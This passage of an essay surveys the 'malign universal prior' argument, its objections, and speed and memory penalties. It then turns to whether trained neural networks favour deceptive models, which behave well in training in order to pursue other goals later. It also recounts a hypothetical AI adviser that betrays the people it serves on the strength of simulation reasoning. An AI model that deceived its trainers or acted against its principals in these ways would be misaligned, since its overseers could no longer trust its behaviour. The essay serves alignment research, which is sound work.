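Xu uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, to estimate how short such a program could be. The rules take 6 bytes in one programming language. Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 bytes for an output rule, for a total of about 16 bytes, with a range of 10 to 1,000. The estimate for the starting pattern is especially speculative, since nobody knows what pattern would lead to intelligent life. Xu guesses that the observations of someone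 using the prior to make an important decision would contain far more information, about a million bytes.

The argument depends most on the fifth premise. An honest program for a camera's output needs bits to locate the camera, as described earlier, but the manipulators' program doesn't, because its inhabitants choose their own target. They can concentrate on users whose reference machine happens to give the manipulators' universe a short description. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use such a machine, which saves the manipulators 20 to 30 bits. They save another 10 by targeting only the most important thousandth of decisions.

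A program that makes honest predictions and later switches to deceptive ones doesn't have to be longer than one whose predictions stay honest. The inhabitants decide to deceive through their own reasoning, so the program doesn't have to spell out that decision.

Using K instead of Solomonoff probability would not keep the manipulators out. If many of their programs print the same false continuation of the user's data, then by the coding theorem a single program for that finite string has at least a fixed fraction of their total weight.

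### Objections and replies

The most detailed objection is that the inhabitants could not control the output. Michael Cohen points out in *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* (2021) that nothing inside a simulated universe reveals how the program turns that universe into output. In one of his examples, the program has 80 output instructions, and each may write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. The inhabitants face 3^80 possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, and intelligence doesn't help them guess which one is correct.

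Christiano replied in the discussion of Cohen's post that the manipulators don't need to guess the exact rule. They could write their message in many places at once, for example in star-sized clumps of matter or in the highest-energy events in their universe. An honest program also needs a rule for its output, and reading the data on one particular hard drive takes a very complicated one. Christiano's argument therefore depends on whether a deliberate beacon is easier to read out than an ordinary camera. He is confident that it is, but he gives examples rather than a calculation. A reviewer of Xu's post asked for at least a rough count of the short programs that contain manipulators and of those that contain people who use the prior.

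In another review of the post, John Wentworth objected that Solomonoff's method is guaranteed, with enough data, to predict as well as any computable predictor, so manipulators who distort its predictions lose their weight. He thinks they could keep their influence only where this guarantee fails, for instance where the world reacts to the predictions. A commenter replied that manipulators could wait for a decision on which no feedback arrives in time.

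The reply is good because the guarantee limits the number of errors but not when they occur. For an honest hypothesis of 1,000 bits, the earlier bound for deterministic sequences allows about 1,386 errors, and a single error could be enough if its consequences are irreversible.

Another objection is that the prior is uncomputable, so beings inside a program can't use it or simulate anyone who does. The blogger nostalgebraist makes this point in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024). It is true of the exact prior, but people in our universe can't use that either. They would use a computable approximation, and simulated beings with enough computing power could predict what it does.

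The argument may not depend on the Solomonoff prior. David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, imagines an AI adviser that hands over planets to hostile aliens because it believes it is in a simulation whose makers want to influence AI advisers in other universes. A farmer on one of the planets asks why anyone would simulate a poor farmer's life in such detail. The AI and the farmer have different evidence about whether they are in a simulation, so an AI could act on a belief that the people it serves have no reason to share. Any AI that takes such hypotheses seriously could reason this way, whichever complexity measure it uses.

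In April 2025, Cole Wyeth partly accepted Christiano's view in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. He had previously thought that if Solomonoff's method gives substantial weight to a simulation hypothesis, we should too. He now accepts that the method is flawed because it does not assume that the predictor runs on a computer inside the world. It therefore treats observations from the inside of a star as just as likely as observations from a robot. A universe whose inhabitants simulate only decision makers would explain why the observations come from a robot.

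But Wyeth lists many obstacles for the manipulators. Life has to evolve in their universe fairly early, because a very late time may take many bits to specify. The inhabitants need enormous computing power, a strong interest in other universes and perhaps an agreement with rival manipulators. Their influence also fades, because each important moment that passes without interference is evidence against them. He guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

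Wyeth also quotes Wei Dai's argument that a civilization could run a trillion simulations of our world, each with about as much weight as the real one. If each copy is as easy to locate as the original, a trillion copies raise the manipulators' total weight by 40 bits. But if picking out one copy takes 40 bits, the extra copies don't raise the total.

### How much the argument needs free computation

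The first and fourth premises seem to depend most on unlimited computation, since it takes a long time to evolve intelligent life and then simulate other universes to find users of the prior. Xu suggests that a speed prior might therefore reduce the manipulators' weight, though manipulators in a universe with very fast inhabitants could still outweigh the other hypotheses.

To see how much depends on the size of the penalty, we can add a manipulators' program to the earlier example of a lawful universe. That example has two honest programs, one for the whole universe (1,000 bits, 2^400 steps) and one for only what the observer sees (1,200 bits, 2^100 steps). The manipulators' program has 900 bits and takes 2^420 steps. It is shorter than both honest programs because it doesn't say where the observer is, and it is about a million times slower than the whole-universe program because its inhabitants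 simulate our whole universe inside theirs.

| | Whole universe | Observer only | Manipulators | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 1,000 bits | 1,200 bits | 900 bits | manipulators, by 100 bits |
| Length plus log time, as in S_Kt | 1,400 bits | 1,300 bits | 1,320 bits | observer only, by 20 bits |
| Twice the length plus log time, as in S_Fast | 2,400 bits | 2,500 bits | 2,220 bits | manipulators, by 180 bits |
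| Length alone, with a limit of 2^150 steps | excluded | 1,200 bits | excluded | observer only |

Running a million times slower adds only 20 bits to the manipulators' total, so both speed priors still give them more weight than the honest simulation of the whole universe. Under S_Kt, only the program that skips most of the universe gets more weight than they do. The manipulators could also simulate only the observer. If that reduced their running time to 2^350 steps, their total would be 1,250 bits and they would get more weight than that program too.

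A strict time limit excludes the manipulators in this example, but a commenter on Wyeth's post pointed out that such limits usually also exclude our universe. The best remaining program might then be an efficient predictor that nobody designed, and it could have goals of its own. Another commenter replied that the usual error bounds still hold for programs within the limit. However, those bounds don't prevent an error at a critical moment.

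Vanessa Kosoy, in her review of Xu's post, argues that the problem also affects speed priors and neural networks. A powerful predictor can reason about which kinds of beings are common in simple universes and what they would probably want, which takes far less computation than simulating those universes step by step. If she is right, none of the premises strictly requires unlimited computation. A speed prior would exclude programs that simulate whole universes, but programs that reason about them efficiently could cause the same problem.

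Xu also considers choosing the reference machine at random, for instance by making it depend on precise historical data. Manipulators who couldn't predict the choice would lose the 20 to 30 bits they gain from targeting particular machines. This would not work against manipulators who can simulate our history accurately.

### Not charging for the observer's location

Kosoy's own solution is to remove the advantage that manipulative hypotheses get from being shorter. She illustrates this advantage with a story about a godlike being that wizards have summoned to save their world. The being finds that the world has simple laws, but these laws don't explain why it is the summoned being and not a milkmaid. A simulation whose makers care only about the summoned being would explain this, so the being starts serving the supposed simulators.

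In infra-Bayesian physicalism, the honest hypothesis doesn't need extra bits to specify the observer's location. Suppose that 400 of the honest program's 1,000 bits in the example specify the camera, and that 100 of the manipulators' 900 bits specify an output channel. Without those bits, the honest hypothesis takes 600 bits and the manipulators' takes 800, so the honest one is 200 bits shorter and gets more prior weight.

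A commenter agreed that this removes one of the manipulators' advantages, but doubted that it solves the problem, because the manipulators could still concentrate on important decisions. Kosoy replied that once the honest hypothesis no longer needs extra bits to specify the observer's location, the manipulators' universe explains nothing about physics that the honest one doesn't. She also suggested confidence thresholds, so that an AI acts only when it is sure enough. The commenter noted that thresholds help only if the honest hypothesis is at most about 30 bits longer than the manipulators'. If the difference is larger, the AI would be more than 99.9999999 per cent sure of the wrong hypothesis.

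*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* argues that even a predictor that regards itself as part of the universe could be vulnerable, because manipulators could build physical "zoos" that reproduce the user's situation instead of simulating it. So removing the complexity penalty for locating the observer doesn't guarantee that the honest hypothesis will outweigh manipulative ones, though it makes the honest one much more competitive.

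### An agent that pays for memory

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter, 2020) uses a penalty on computation to prove that an agent will eventually stop seeking power. The agent works with a human operator in a sealed room. It acts in episodes and maximizes only the reward the operator gives it in the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode, so power over the outside world can't increase that reward.

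But the agent has to learn this from experience. A different model could also predict every reward so far correctly, while treating reward as depending on what happens outside after the door opens. An agent that planned with that model would have a reason to influence the outside world. Both models fit the data, so only the prior can favour the harmless one.

Cohen and his co-authors multiply each model's weight by a constant β below 1 for every unit of memory it uses during an episode. They assume that any accurate model of the dangerous kind needs more memory than the true model, because it has to keep track of the outside world as well as the room.

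Suppose a dangerous model needs 300 more units of memory than the true one, but its program is 400 bits shorter. If β is 1/2, the penalty for the extra memory is 300 bits, so the dangerous model still has more prior weight, by 100 bits. If β is 1/4, the penalty is 600 bits, and the true model has more prior weight, by 200 bits. The main theorem is that as β approaches zero, the probability that the agent eventually plans only with harmless models approaches 1. The agent also eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who sometimes chooses its actions.

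This penalty is far heavier than the one in Levin complexity. Each unit of memory adds a fixed number of bits, so doubling a large memory could add millions. But the result concerns only what happens eventually, so it leaves the early episodes unprotected, and the agent would take far too long to run in practice. The assumption about memory may also fail, because a dangerous model might describe the outside world so crudely that it needs almost no extra memory.

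### Deception in trained models

Training a neural network also selects one hypothesis from many that fit the data. Xu notes that Christiano applied much the same argument to the prior implicit in neural networks. The main arguments about deception and speed date from around 2018 to 2022, before today's models existed.

A deceptive model in this sense has a goal other than the intended one, but behaves well in training because it expects this to help it achieve its goal later. The researcher Evan Hubinger argues that deceptive models may be simple to describe but slow to run. An honest model has to contain the intended goal, which may be complicated. A deceptive model can have almost any long-term goal, including a very simple one, and work out that it should behave well for now. But it has to do this reasoning while it runs, which an honest model doesn't.

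For example, suppose an honest model's goal takes 300 bits to describe, and the model takes 2^20 steps to choose an action. A deceptive model's goal takes 20 bits, but the model takes 2^25 steps. The rest of their programs are equally long.

| Penalty | Honest model | Deceptive model | Simpler model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 300 bits | 20 bits | deceptive, by 280 bits |
| Length plus log time | 320 bits | 45 bits | deceptive, by 275 bits |
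| Length plus 1 bit per 2^16 steps | 316 bits | 532 bits | honest, by 216 bits |

Levin complexity barely helps the honest model, because running 32 times as long adds only 5 bits. Only a penalty proportional to running time is strong enough here. Counting all programs could make deception more likely, since many different simple goals would lead to the same good behaviour during training.

Circuit size also grows in proportion to the amount of computation, which led researchers to ask whether the smallest circuit for a task could be deceptive. Hubinger argued in September 2019 that it could be, despite the expectation that removing the gates that do the scheming would leave a smaller circuit for the same task. LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments* lists his post as *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*. As Xu summarizes the idea, even a fast program can contain a slower one. For example, the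 fast program might search for a neural network and then use the one it finds.

Finding a fast network can take longer than finding a slow one. Suppose it takes an hour to find a network that answers a question in 10 milliseconds, but only a minute to find one that takes 20. Finding the network and answering 1,000 questions then takes 3,610 seconds with the faster network and 80 seconds with the slower one. Minimizing total computation therefore favors the slower network, whose extra computation per question could go towards deception. So minimizing total computation doesn't rule out deception, though this example doesn't show that deception is likely.

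Strong penalties on computation also make models less capable. They discourage the long calculations that hard problems require and can favour memorizing answers over finding the rule behind them, as with the smallest-circuit predictor described earlier. A commenter on Xu's post similarly argued that if some manipulative hypotheses predict better than anything else available, removing them leaves a weaker predictor, and its users may be at a disadvantage against people who keep those hypotheses.

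Christiano's concern about neural networks is also partly about this competition. He thinks the networks' built-in prior may suit AIs with certain simple goals better than AIs that must answer difficult questions about what people want. If so, a poor prior would harm the aligned systems more than the others.

### What neural networks favour

Whether any of this applies to real systems depends on which functions training tends to find. Much recent evidence suggests that networks favour simple functions because more parameter settings produce them. This bias resembles Solomonoff probability, with parameter settings in place of programs.

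In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this on functions that give a yes-or-no answer for each of the 128 possible strings of seven bits. They chose a network's parameters at random 100 million times and recorded which functions resulted. A function's probability fell roughly exponentially as its complexity increased, which they estimated by compressing the function's table of answers.

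They then weakened this preference by drawing the parameters from a wider range. After training on 64 of the 128 strings, networks with the weaker preference did significantly worse on the remaining strings when the target function was simple. There are 2^64 functions that fit the training strings perfectly, and choosing among them at random did no better than guessing. Under the weaker preference, each of the simplest functions was still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. But there are so many more complex functions that the networks usually produced one anyway.

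However, training does not simply pick a random parameter setting that fits the data. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) studied small networks whose parameters could take only two values. They estimated the most common accuracy on new images among all settings that classified every training image correctly, and compared it with the accuracy after training by gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce errors. The table shows their results for one network on handwritten digits.

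| Training images | Most common setting | Gradient descent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 points |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 points |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 points |

The gap generally shrank with more data, though in a deeper network it rose from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 images. Counting parameter settings therefore explains part of what training finds, but the training method also matters. These networks had at most about 152,000 parameters, so the balance could differ in large models.

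Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, connect parameter counting with Solomonoff probability mathematically. They consider models that have a computable description and satisfy certain technical conditions. For each one, they construct a program that picks parameters at random and then generates data from them. Since this program is one of those that Solomonoff probability counts, the complexity of n data points is at most

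the model's best achievable coding cost + λ log n + smaller terms

The learning coefficient λ measures how quickly the share of nearly optimal parameter settings shrinks as the required accuracy increases. In an ordinary model with 1,000 parameters, λ is 500, so for a million data points λ log n is about 10,000 bits. If many parameter settings work equally well, λ could be 50 and λ log n only about 1,000 bits. This is only an upper bound, because another program might describe the data more briefly. It also applies to a model that averages over parameter settings, not one trained by gradient descent.

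Some functions are hard to learn even though they are simple by every measure based on programs. In a parity problem, the answer depends on whether an odd number of certain input bits are 1, and the learner isn't told which bits matter. If 10 of 20 input bits matter, it takes about 18 bits to specify which ones, and checking them takes only a few steps. K and Kt are therefore both low, but gradient descent struggles because finding some of the relevant bits doesn't help until it has found them all.

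Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained two kinds of network on such problems. Transformers, the design behind most language models, did better with noisy labels than plain layered networks, but had difficulty learning complex parities even from large amounts of data. The plain networks improved steadily with more data. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different training settings, so the design may not explain the whole difference. Paren also notes that researchers don't agree on what "simple" means for a network. Some count the straight pieces in the boundary between its answers, for example, while others count the parameters it needs.

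None of these experiments tested whether training prefers functions that take less time to compute. A standard network does the same amount of computation for every input of a given size, whichever function it has learned. This is closer to a fixed time limit than to a speed prior, and a language model can exceed that limit by writing out intermediate steps.

The amount of data matters too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose that a network trained on N examples behaves as if it were minimizing

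bits to describe the model + N × average bits to encode each answer with the model

In their experiments, networks had to judge whether a handwritten digit was small or large. The digit's colour was a simple but unreliable clue, its shape was more complicated but reliable, and hidden watermarks were highly predictive but required a lot of memorization. As the data grew, the networks switched from one clue to another much as this formula predicts. For example, if using shape takes 1,000 more bits than using colour but saves 0.1 bits per image, a network should switch to shape at about 10,000 images.

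If an honest model and a deceptive one give identical answers throughout training, the formula's second term is the same for both. More data of the same kind would then never make up for the honest model's longer description, so developers would need either examples on which the two models behave differently or a prior that favours the honest one.
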